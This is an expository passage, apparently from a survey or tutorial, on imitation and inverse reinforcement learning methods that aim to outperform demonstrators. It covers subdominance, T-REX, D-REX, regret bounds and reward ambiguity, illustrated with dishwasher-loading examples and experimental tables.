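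The learner drove more safely after watching the bad driver, or nobody at all, than after watching the fast one. The fast driver was already at top speed, so the learner could not improve on speed, and v* was 0. Slowing down would have made the learner worse than the demonstrator under a reward that counts only speed, so it kept its speed and still hit a car every two seconds. A demonstrator who is excellent on one feature and terrible on another can therefore restrict the learner more than one who is terrible on all of them. The learner did collide less often than the fast driver, but the theorem did not guarantee this, because with v* = 0 it guarantees only the fast driver's own score.

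More recent theoretical work takes a similar approach. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues look for a policy that performs well under every reward in a class assumed to contain the true one. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) combines a min-max problem with prior beliefs about the costs.

### Beating each demonstration separately

On average, the kitchen mixture beats the owner on both features, but every evening it falls below the owner's average on one of them. On B evenings there are 5 bowls instead of 6, and on C evenings there are 3 pans instead of 4. A household that needs four clean pans for breakfast would have too few on six evenings out of eleven.

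Another problem with averages is that if half the demonstrations are careless, a learner can beat the average and still be much worse than the careful half. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury et al., 2022) therefore compares the learner with each demonstration separately. It measures costs, such as time taken or dishes left dirty, so lower numbers are better.

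A run Pareto dominates a demonstration if its cost is no higher on any feature. Its total cost is then no higher under any non-negative weights, because multiplying each inequality by its weight and adding them up preserves the direction. This holds even if demonstrators have different weights. If one cares mostly about time and another about cleanliness, both will prefer a run that is quicker and cleaner than either of their demonstrations.

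Ziebart and colleagues call a learner γ-superhuman if it Pareto dominates a randomly chosen human demonstration with probability at least γ. A learner with γ = 0.8 does at least as well on every listed cost as four in five demonstrations. The kitchen mixture would have γ = 0 against an owner who produced exactly 4 pans and 6 bowls every evening, even though it is guaranteed to do better on average.

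It is hard to train a learner to maximise γ directly, because γ changes in jumps. A run that is one second too slow fails to dominate, just like a run that is an hour too slow, so the learner gets no signal that it is getting closer. Ziebart and colleagues replace γ with a smoother measure, subdominance. For feature k it is

max(0, α_k·(learner's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1).

This is a hinge loss, which is zero once the learner beats the demonstration on feature k by at least 1/α_k and rises linearly as it falls short of that margin. The total loss is either the sum over the features or the largest single value. Without the extra 1, the sum is the largest amount by which the learner's cost could exceed the demonstration's if an adversary chose each weight between 0 and α_k, so the method is closely related to Syed and Schapire's game.

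Suppose the robot takes 8 minutes and leaves 3 dishes dirty, and both values of α are 0.5, so the required margins are 2 minutes and 2 dishes. Consider three demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Subdominance for time | Subdominance for dirty dishes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes, 4 dirty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 minutes, 9 dirty | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 20 minutes, 10 dirty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot dominates the 12-minute demonstration, but not by the full margin. It fails to dominate the 7-minute one because it is a minute slower. It beats the 20-minute one by enough that small changes in its behaviour don't affect the loss. Demonstrations that still influence training are called support demonstrations, after the support vectors in support vector machines. Careless demonstrations usually end up having no influence, so nobody has to identify and remove them.

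In each training iteration, the learner computes the lowest-cost behaviour for its current cost weights and finds the support demonstrations for each feature. It then adjusts the margins and puts more weight on the features where it does not yet outperform the demonstrations by enough.

### From the demonstrations to other people

Ziebart and colleagues prove two bounds on how the learner will compare with people who are not in the data. Both bounds assume that new demonstrations come from the same population as the old ones.

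The simpler bound counts the support demonstrations. Imagine leaving out one demonstration, retraining, and checking whether the learner dominates the missing one. If it wasn't a support demonstration, leaving it out changes nothing, and the learner still dominates it. In the worst case, the learner fails on every support demonstration. So, on average over training sets,

γ ≥ 1 − (number of support demonstrations)/N,

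where N is the total number of demonstrations. With 20 support demonstrations out of 100, the learner should dominate at least 80% of new ones.

The other bound uses the mean m and the standard deviation s of the N subdominance values. If the learner is even slightly worse than a demonstration on some feature, that feature alone contributes more than 1. The learner therefore dominates whenever the total is below 1, and a version of Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a new value can be that far above the mean. For m below 1,

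γ ≥ 1 − 1/N − ((N² − 1)/N²)·s²/(1 − m)².

With N = 100, m = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the last term is 0.9999 × 0.09/0.64, or about 0.141, so the bound is 1 − 0.01 − 0.141, or about 0.85. More demonstrations would hardly help, because the bound stays below 0.86 however large N is. Consistency matters much more, since doubling s to 0.6 lowers the bound to about 0.43.

The calculation treats the 100 values as a random sample of what the finished learner will face. If the engineer trained the learner to make those same values small, they will probably be smaller than the values on new demonstrations, so it would be safer to compute m and s from demonstrations kept out of training.

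### Moving a cursor

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on people moving a computer cursor to a circle on the screen. Twenty people each did 300 pointing tasks, 200 for training and 100 for testing. The costs were the squared distance from the target, the squared velocity and the squared acceleration. Each was added up over the movement and measured separately along the direct line to the target and at right angles to it.

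The learner dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, while the best trajectory from the comparison method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, dominated 50%. That method infers a cost function by assuming that the probability of a person choosing a movement falls exponentially with its cost. A few very poor movements can distort the estimate because the method assumes they are extremely rare.

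Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the older method to as much as 72%. The same cleaning gradually made the new method worse because it removed support demonstrations that resembled the test data. The older method overtook the new one once 70% of the demonstrations were gone. When Ziebart and colleagues cleaned the test data in the same way, the new method stayed ahead at every level. Its advantage therefore depends on training with the same mix of people it will later be compared with.

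This is good evidence that the method handles uneven human data, but the task is easy for a machine. The program had an exact model of how the cursor would respond, its movements had no tremor, and six numbers fully described what counted as a good movement.

### Decisions that are fair in several ways

Listing the costs is harder when people disagree about what is fair. Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart (2023), in *Superhuman Fairness*, applied subdominance to yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. They used four costs:

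- the share of wrong predictions;
- the difference between the groups in how often people get a "yes";
- the difference in error rates, among people whose correct answer is "yes" and among those whose correct answer is "no";
- the difference in how often a given decision turns out to be right.

In general, no set of decisions can remove all three group differences, and most methods require someone to specify a trade-off. Memarrast and colleagues instead try to beat existing decisions on all four costs at once. If decision-makers were aiming for a reasonable compromise but made mistakes, the learner can remove some of those mistakes without anyone having to state the compromise.

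Memarrast and colleagues used census data on 45,222 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and COMPAS data on 6,172 people to predict who will reoffend. They used existing fairness algorithms, rather than people, to generate 50 sets of reference decisions for each dataset. In some tests, they first flipped 20% of the correct answers and group labels at random.

On the census data, the learner beat 96% of the reference sets on all four costs, and 100% when the references came from corrupted data. On COMPAS, it beat 100% of the reference sets from clean data and 98% of those from corrupted data. The best of five comparison methods beat only 42% on the clean census data.

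The clean COMPAS result is less impressive than it looks, because two of the comparison methods also beat 100% of the references. One of them was better than the new learner on three of the four costs. It got 34.6% of predictions wrong, compared with 36.7% for the new learner. The gap between the groups' rates of "yes" decisions was 1.0 percentage points, compared with 4.1, and the difference in error rates was 7.7 points, compared with 12.5. On the fourth cost it was slightly worse, at 17.4 points compared with 17.1. Most people would prefer the older method, yet both have γ = 1. Once a learner beats every demonstration, γ is as uninformative as the ordinary floor, because it measures how many demonstrations the learner beats but not by how much.

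Memarrast and colleagues also point out that their classifier doesn't account for any notion of fairness missing from the list. And if the original decision-makers were not trying to be fair, the classifier could beat them on every measure and still be unfair.

### Good enough for the demonstrator

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from Herbert Simon's theory that people facing a hard task usually settle for an acceptable result rather than look for the best one. For example, a novice may be content to land a simulated spacecraft slowly and jerkily. Even without information about what each person would accept, a learner that does at least as well as the person's demonstration on every listed cost meets any standard the demonstration met, provided the standard depends only on those costs.

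Their method adjusts the policy directly to reduce subdominance, without first inferring a cost function. It can also compare short stretches of a run, so the learner can learn one skilful manoeuvre from a demonstration that ends badly.

In five simulated tasks, Shah and colleagues took 100 demonstrations from a program that was far from optimal. The main version of their method beat the demonstrations' average true return in all five. For example, it scored 268 against 113 on the lunar lander and 1,688 against 891 with a two-legged walking robot. They also collected lunar landings from people who were not experts. On this data, the main version averaged 193 against the people's 173, while every comparison method scored below zero. But four other versions of their method also did worse than the people, so outscoring them depended on choosing the right version.

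Because these are simulations with a known score, they also allow a direct test of whether beating people on the listed costs makes a learner better. Shah and colleagues calculated how often each learner dominated a demonstration, divided by how often one demonstration dominated another. On three of the five tasks, the method with the highest ratio had a lower true return than the average demonstration:

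| Task | Method with the highest ratio | Ratio | Its true return | Demonstrations' average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | Adversarial imitation (GAIL) | 6.40 | 601 | 858 |
| Walking robot | Behaviour cloning | 8.73 | 526 | 891 |
| Lunar lander | Subdominance with learned costs | 2.24 | −269 | 113 |

On the lunar lander, the main version had a ratio of only 1.03 but a return of 268. Shah and colleagues take the high ratios of the version with learned costs as some evidence that a learner doesn't need to know the demonstrator's list of costs. But that version's return of −269 suggests that learning without the list can fail badly.

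A learner can lower its costs without improving its true return by failing quickly. Shah and colleagues describe a task in which every step costs 10 until the learner succeeds. A person who takes four steps before succeeding incurs a total cost of 40. A learner that takes two steps and then fails incurs 30, counting the failed state, so it dominates the person without having done the task. An engineer can correct this by adding costly steps after a failure, but only after noticing that the listed costs favor giving up.

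### Quantities missing from the list

All these guarantees assume that the list contains everything that matters, with the right signs. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states that if the true cost lies outside the assumed class, the learner is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert.

Suppose the kitchen robot's list leaves out broken glasses. The owner breaks none, policy B breaks two a run and policy C breaks one. The mixture that gained 1.73 on both listed features breaks about 1.45 glasses a run. If pans and bowls are each worth half a point and each broken glass subtracts 2 points, the owner scores 5 and the robot about 3.8. Behaviour cloning would have protected the glasses even though they were not on the list, but a learner that departs from the owner's behaviour to improve the listed features loses this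 protection.

Syed and Schapire's theorem allows for small omissions. If the best admissible reward differs from the true one by at most ε_R at every step, the margin grows by 2ε_R/(1 − d), where d is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With ε_R = 0.05 and d = 0.9, this increase is a tenth of the largest possible return. But ε_R is the largest error across all situations, including those that only the learner reaches, so the engineer would need to know the true reward to calculate it.

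The harm an omission can do depends on how hard the learner optimises and on whether the listed and unlisted quantities compete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a world with limited resources in which a person cares about several quantities and a machine's objective includes only some of them. Under certain conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off, with no limit on how much. In the kitchen, a robot rewarded only for clean dishes could keep using more water and electricity for ever smaller gains. The paper also considers letting the person revise the objective at regular intervals, which would let the household add the electricity bill.

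*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, under fairly general conditions, any misspecification, however small, leaves room for some catastrophic objective. But the objective constructed in the proof is rather unnatural, and the paper predicts that most natural objectives will be well aligned if they have to meet a strict enough condition. An incomplete list of features therefore does not necessarily lead to disaster, but dominance on the listed features cannot rule it out.

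Engineers can use the demonstrations to find some mistakes in a feature list. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models how much attention a person pays to each feature. If an owner puts the bowls in a different place every evening, the recordings are weak evidence about whether the place matters, so the robot should ask. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence to choose which comparisons to show a person. Both methods start from a candidate list of features, which may come from an engineer or a language model. They can show that the recordings contain too little evidence about glaze wear if it is on the list, but they can't show that someone forgot to include it.

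Other work defines the admissible rewards without a list of features. Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, compare the learner's whole distribution of rewards with that of the demonstrations, across a range of reward functions. Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, ask each user to rank some outputs, and treat every reward that agrees with the ranking as admissible for that user. If every user ranks one output at least as high as another, the learner can move probability from the worse output to the better one without making anyone worse off.

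The 2026 method was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Both simulated users preferred short routes, but one also wanted to avoid certain regions. The method improved on the starting policy by 0.62 standard deviations for the first user and 0.44 for the second. Two comparison methods produced larger gains for the first user, of 0.84 and 1.80, but made the second worse off by 0.40 and 0.22. The guarantee covers anything that affected the users' rankings, whether or not an engineer thought to measure it. It doesn't cover harms that the users overlooked when they ranked the outputs, and it doesn't allow the learner to improve where their rankings conflict.

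## Inferring the reward and optimising beyond the demonstrations

The dominance guarantees depend on someone listing the quantities that matter. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer what matters from the demonstrations. The learner looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then for the policy that maximises that reward. For example, an owner who drops a bowl on the way to the rack presumably wanted it in the rack, and a robot with a steadier grip could put it there every time.

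Most methods that infer a reward from demonstrations leave little room to improve on the demonstrator. They search for a reward that makes the demonstrations look nearly optimal, so the demonstrator's mistakes become part of the inferred goal. To do better, a learner has to distinguish those mistakes from what the demonstrator wanted, and behaviour alone is not enough to tell them apart.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

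A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any recording. Less trivial rewards can fit too. Suppose reward at each step counts for 90% as much as reward at the step before, and the true reward for loading the dishwasher is altered so that the robot loses 4.5 points whenever it picks up a bowl and gains 5 points at the next step, when it puts the bowl down. After the one-step discount, the gain counts for 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points, which cancels the loss. Every policy keeps the return it had before, so recordings of the owner cannot be used to tell the altered reward from the true one.

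The same trick works with any function Φ of the situation s. Adding Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] to the reward, where s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor, changes every policy's return by the same amount. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour identifies a reward only up to changes of this kind, however much data the learner has.

This ambiguity does no harm as long as the kitchen stays the same. But if someone starts handing the robot its bowls, then under the altered reward it gains 5 points for putting down each bowl without first losing 4.5 for picking it up. The robot could earn a high reward by accepting the same bowl and putting it down again and again.

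An inferred reward can also miss differences between the options that the demonstrator never chose. If the owner always puts the bread knife in the cutlery basket, a reward of 1 for the basket and 0 for anywhere else fits these demonstrations perfectly. But leaving the knife on the counter only means washing it by hand, whereas putting it under the spray arm could wreck the dishwasher. When the basket is full, a robot optimising this reward has no reason to prefer the counter.

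Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the data the feasible set. If the engineer assumes that the owner is optimal, this set contains only the rewards under which no policy beats the owner. If the engineer assumes only that the owner is within t points of optimal, the set also contains rewards under which some policy beats the owner by up to t points. The set grows with t, so allowing more room for improvement makes it harder to tell from the recordings what would count as an improvement.

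### Separating goals from mistakes

The recordings of the owner who blocks the spray arm with a saucepan every night fit two explanations equally well. The owner may want everything clean and not have noticed the problem, or may care mostly about the saucepan and not mind about the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and errors. Even if the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, every reward remains possible, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway. Watching an optimal person in many environments can resolve some other ambiguities, but not necessarily this one. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong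 and Mindermann conclude that whatever the learner does, some reward that fits the data gives it at least half the largest possible loss.

The usual response to this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

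- The owner wants nothing, and would load the dishwasher this way whatever the reward was.
- The owner is perfectly rational and wants only to perform exactly these actions.
- The owner wants to avoid exactly these actions, and always makes the worst available choice.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the owner's policy and a few more lines of code. A realistic explanation has to describe the owner's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and they seem to have more effect for chocolate than for wine. Every realistic explanation also has a counterpart of almost the same length that reverses both the reward and the planner, so that the owner wants dirty dishes but is very bad at getting them.

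Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are among the simplest, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They offer only qualitative arguments, not a proof, that the realistic explanation is more complex. But the mirror image alone makes simplicity an unreliable guide, because a robot that inferred the reward with the wrong sign would try to produce dirty dishes.

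People recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what counts as rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation. A learner also needs some assumption of this kind to outperform its demonstrator.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

One way to supply it is to have someone rank the demonstrations from worst to best. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses such a ranking in an algorithm called T-REX. The algorithm trains a neural network to give each situation a reward, so that higher-ranked demonstrations receive higher totals. A second program then learns by trial and error to maximise the inferred reward.

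The training uses the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparisons, which dates from 1952. If the network gives two runs i and j total rewards of R_i and R_j, the model's probability that j is the better run is

P(j is better than i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

Suppose the total rewards for two runs are 1 and 3. The model gives the second run an 88% chance of being better. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct order. If the ranking also puts the second run higher, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the first run higher, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two totals towards the opposite order. An all-zero reward gives every pair a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.69 whichever run is ranked higher.

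Twelve demonstrations provide only 66 pairwise comparisons, which is very few for training a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore take short clips from the demonstrations and label each pair of clips by the ranking of the demonstrations they came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a bad demonstration can contain a good moment, but this method produces thousands of comparisons.

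They tested T-REX on eight Atari games. The demonstrators were programs that had only partly learned to play, and the rankings came from the true scores. The network saw the screen with the score and the number of lives hidden. In a second test, online workers watched pairs of videos and chose the better player. The results below are the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true rankings | Accuracy of workers' rankings | T-REX, workers' rankings |
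|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With the true rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four of them. With the workers' rankings, it beat the best demonstration in five. The accuracy of the workers' rankings explains little of the variation between games. On Beam Rider the workers were right only 63% of the time, yet the score hardly changed, while on Hero they were right 78% of the time and the learner scored almost nothing.

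Hero is a maze game in which the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. Brown and colleagues saw failures similar to the one on Hero when they trained T-REX on recordings of human novices. T-REX beat the best novice on Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but it scored 551 on Ms Pacman against the best novice's 1,360, and 0 on Montezuma's Revenge against 2,600. Like Hero, Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge require the player to navigate a maze and balance several objectives.

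A high score does not show that the learner has inferred the right goal, either. On Q\*bert, the predicted rewards of new runs matched their true scores poorly. The learner did well because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. On Pong, the network learned to reward long games without a clear winner. Both learners beat their demonstrators, so comparing scores alone would not have revealed either problem.

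### Making the rankings with noise

Ranking takes effort, and many existing recordings have no rankings. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generate the rankings automatically with an algorithm called D-REX:

1. Train a copy of the demonstrator by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the copy many times, replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari tests, the share of random actions ranged from 2% to 100%.
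3. Rank the runs by how much noise they contain, with the least noisy at the top.
4. Infer a reward from this ranking with T-REX, and optimise it.

The method assumes that the copy is much better than random play and that adding noise makes it worse. If the copy chooses the best action in 80% of situations and there are many possible actions, replacing a quarter of its actions with random ones reduces this to about 60%. In the experiments, average performance did fall fairly steadily as the noise increased.

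The inferred reward is higher for whatever becomes rarer as the noise increases. In the kitchen, random placements would leave fewer bowls in the racks, so the robot would infer that bowls belong there. They would also leave the saucepan under the spray arm less often, so the robot would infer that the owner wants it there. Noise can therefore help a learner disregard a demonstrator's random slips, but it also leads the learner to treat a consistent mistake as a goal.

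D-REX beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots and on six of seven Atari games. To check that it had learned more than to stay alive, Brown and colleagues also trained a program that simply received one point for every step it survived:

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
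| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX did better than the survival program in every game except Pong, which is good evidence that it had inferred something about how to play. But the survival program also beat the best demonstration on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert without inferring anything from the demonstrator, so beating a weak player in these games is easy. D-REX's score on Q\*bert comes from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

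The method also needed some human knowledge. Without extra examples, the learner would sometimes stay at the start screen and collect a small predicted reward indefinitely. Brown and colleagues added four runs in which the player did nothing and ranked them last. They argue that doing nothing is usually worse than trying, though they note that it might be the best choice in a very risky task.

### How accurate the inferred reward has to be

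Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which the learner is sure to beat its demonstrator. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of features, with the weights scaled as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The true reward differs from it by at most ‖ε‖∞ in any situation. The learner's feature expectations differ from those of the best policy by at most ε_Φ on any one feature. The learner outperforms the demonstrations if

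J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ).

The proof bounds how far the learner can fall short of the best policy. Under the inferred reward, their expected returns differ by at most ε_Φ, because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The error in the reward can make the best policy look worse than it is by up to ‖ε‖∞ at every step, and make the learner look better by the same amount. With discounting, these errors add up to at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), which is the second term. If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than the sum of these two terms, the learner must outperform the demonstrator.

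With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 and ε_Φ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.3. Suppose the best loading policy scores 9.5 out of 10. An owner who scores 9.0 is 0.5 below it, which is more than 0.3, so the robot is guaranteed to do better. The condition gets harder to meet as demonstrators improve. If the owner practises and reaches 9.3, the gap is only 0.2 and the guarantee no longer holds, unless the better demonstrations also make the inferred reward more accurate.

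In this example, the proof guarantees that the same robot scores at least 9.5 − 0.3 = 9.2 whoever the demonstrator is. This guarantee is more useful than the comparison with the demonstrator, which only shows whether 9.2 is above or below the owner's score.

As with Syed and Schapire's allowance for omitted features, an engineer can't check the condition without knowing the true reward, which also determines the best policy. If the inferred reward is wrong by 0.1 in a single situation that no policy reaches, the required gap grows from 0.3 to 2.1, although the robot behaves as before. The condition can also fail when two policies are equally good but have very different features, for example if one puts all the mugs on the left and the other puts them on the right. In that case ε_Φ is large even though the robot has lost no reward.

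Brown and colleagues give a separate argument for why rankings should make the reward more accurate. If run j is better than run i, the true weights w satisfy w·(Φ_j − Φ_i) > 0, where Φ_i and Φ_j are the feature totals of the two runs. Each comparison therefore rules out all the weights on one side of a plane. If every comparison removes about half of the remaining weights, seven eliminate more than 99% of the original ones. Comparisons chosen at random from all possible runs might come close to this, but Brown and colleagues accept that nobody can collect them in practice. Runs by one demonstrator tend to be similar, so many of their comparisons rule out the same weights. The remaining 1% could also include a reward that leads to terrible behaviour.

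### Measuring the shortfall from the best policy

The shortfall from the best policy is called regret, or policy loss. It can rank learners differently from the ratio of their performance to the demonstrator's. In the T-REX experiments with a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, one learner travelled 46.9 units when its best demonstration covered 12.5. Another learner, given better demonstrations, travelled 143.4 units when the best covered 89.9. The first went 3.7 times as far as its best demonstration and the second only 1.6 times as far. But a program trained on the true reward travelled 199.1 units, so the first learner fell 152 units short of it and the second 56.

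*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) estimates regret without knowing the true reward. The method uses the demonstrations to work out how probable each of a range of possible rewards is, which gives a probability distribution over rewards called the posterior. This requires a model of the demonstrator, and the paper assumes that the probability of an action a in situation s is proportional to exp(c·Q(s, a)). Here Q(s, a) is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and c is the demonstrator's reliability, which ranges from 0 for someone who acts at random to very large values for someone who never makes a mistake.

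To bound the regret of any policy, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw a large number of rewards from the posterior.
2. For each reward, compute the return of the best policy and subtract the return of the policy under test.
3. Sort these regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Read off a high percentile, moving a little further up the list to allow for the limited number of samples.

With 1,000 samples, the 95th percentile is around the 950th value, and we can be 95% confident that the 961st is at least as high as the true percentile. This confidence accounts only for sampling error in the first step, not for the possibility that the posterior itself is wrong.

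Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 small grid worlds with randomly chosen rewards. No policy in these worlds can lose more than about 10 points, so a bound derived from Syed and Schapire's analysis was uninformative, at 142.6 points with one demonstration and 47.5 with nine. The posterior method's bounds averaged 0.94 and 0.13 and were correct in 98% of cases. It would take 23,146 demonstrations to bring the older bound down to 0.94. The older bound is a stronger guarantee, though, because it makes no assumption about which rewards are likely, whereas the posterior method relies on its model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

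The same approach that produced the bound that ranked the three highway policies correctly can also improve a policy directly. In one grid world, a single demonstration showed that red squares were worse than white ones, but not how much worse. Under the most likely reward, they were only slightly worse, and the best policy for that reward would cross them. Brown and Niekum then changed one action at a time, each time making the change that most reduced the 99th percentile of regret, and the resulting policy avoided the red squares.

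Computing the best policy for every sampled reward is slow in anything larger than a grid. Brown later used ranked demonstrations to extend this kind of evaluation to tasks the learner sees only as images, and developed an algorithm that balances expected return against risk across the posterior. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the bound to choose questions for the demonstrator that should reduce the high percentiles of regret.

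### Two robots and three possible rewards

A small posterior shows how regret and the margin over the demonstrator can lead to different choices. Suppose that three rewards could explain an owner's recordings. One robot is fast and the other handles the dishes gently. The returns are:

| What the true reward measures | Probability | Owner | Fast robot | Gentle robot | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
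| Clean dishes only | 0.6 | 60 | 68 | 62 | 70 |
| Clean dishes and water use | 0.3 | 50 | 70 | 65 | 80 |
| Clean dishes and wear on the glaze | 0.1 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 90 |

Both robots beat the owner under every reward, the fast one by at least 8 points and the gentle one by at least 2. An engineer who wants the largest guaranteed margin over the owner would therefore choose the fast robot. But its regret is 2, 10 or 50, depending on which reward is true, while the gentle robot's is 8, 15 or 10. At the 95th percentile, the fast robot's regret is 50 and the gentle robot's is 15, so an engineer who wants to limit regret would choose the gentle one.

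The two criteria disagree because the owner is close to optimal under the first reward and far from it under the third. If the owner is 60 points below the best policy, a robot that beats the owner by 10 points could still gain 50. The criteria agree on average because the gap between the owner and the best policy is the same for both robots. The fast robot has an average margin of 11.8 and an average regret of 9.2, compared with 10.7 and 10.3 for the gentle robot. The choice of percentile also matters. At the 90th percentile, the fast robot's regret is only 10, because that percentile just excludes the wear on the glaze.

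All these figures assume the true reward is one of the three. Suppose the true reward also penalises broken glasses, and the gentle robot breaks several a night by standing them on their edges. Under this reward the owner might score 60, the gentle robot 20 and the best policy 75. The engineer had calculated that the robot was certain to beat the owner and that its regret could not exceed 15, but it would score 40 points less than the owner and have a regret of 55.

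Collecting more recordings wouldn't fix this. The posterior would settle on whichever of the three rewards best predicted the owner's behaviour, and the bound would become more precise but still be incorrect. The learner would treat the owner's care with the glasses as random variation, or as evidence for one of the three rewards.

A wrong model of the demonstrator can have a similar effect. Brown and Niekum tested demonstrators who took a random action 20% of the time. When c was between about 1 and 10, the bounds were accurate. When c was 50, which treats the demonstrators as almost perfect, the method treated their random actions as evidence of their preferences, and the bounds were often below the true regret. The bounds were also tighter at this setting, so an engineer who chose c by how tight the bounds were would have picked the wrong value.

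### Acting without settling on one reward

Most methods choose a single reward that fits the data and optimise it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this doesn't show how much the learner could lose if the choice was wrong. They recommend keeping every reward that fits the data and choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across them. This resembles Syed and Schapire's game against worst-case weights, but the data determine which rewards the adversary can use, and the engineer chooses the loss to suit the purpose.

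How much the ambiguity about the reward matters depends on the choice of loss. If the goal is to imitate the owner, the loss is the absolute difference between the robot's return and the owner's. An exact copy has zero loss under every possible reward, so the ambiguity doesn't matter. If the goal is to find the best policy, the loss is regret, and in the example above the same copy could lose up to 60 points. The recordings contain everything the robot needs to imitate the owner but much less than it needs to find the best policy, which is a large part of why guarantees relative to a demonstrator are so much easier to prove than guarantees relative to the best policy.

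Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data. If the only options were to copy the owner or use one of the two robots, the uninformativeness would be 15 points, the gentle robot's worst regret. An engineer who could not accept a loss of 15 points would have to collect more information or settle for a weaker guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli also give an efficient algorithm for the narrower problem of estimating how much better one policy is than another, and they prove limits on the data it needs. As with the posterior, the approach depends on the true reward being in the set.

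Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aim for an acceptable policy rather than the best one. They define a task by the set of policies that count as acceptable, and call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one. A task-aligned reward doesn't have to be the demonstrator's own reward, or make the demonstrator optimal. They use the demonstrations only to narrow the candidates to rewards under which few policies beat the demonstrator.

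Suppose there are 100 policies for loading the dishwasher, and 20 of them are acceptable. If at least one candidate reward is task-aligned, it ranks all 20 acceptable policies above the other 80. The engineer doesn't know which candidate is aligned, but a policy that ranks in the top 19 under every candidate must also rank in the top 19 under the aligned one, so it is acceptable.

Zhou and Li's algorithm, PAGAR, looks for such a policy by training two policies against each other. It uses the second policy to estimate how well a policy could do under a candidate reward, searches for the candidate under which the main policy has the most regret, and trains the main policy to reduce that regret. In their experiments, PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations, and when the environment changed after training. Their theorems require that some policy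 does reasonably well under all the candidates, including the misaligned ones. Zhou and Li expect the theorems' conditions to hold more often for tasks that either succeed or fail, such as reaching a goal without hitting anything.

The engineer still has to decide how many candidate rewards to keep. If the set is too small, it may contain no task-aligned reward, in which case the guarantee is lost. If it is too large, no policy will do well under every reward in it. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it according to how well the trained policy performs. For the dishwasher, this means someone has to look at a rack loaded in a way the owner never tried and say whether it is acceptable.

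## Learning from human comparisons instead of demonstrations

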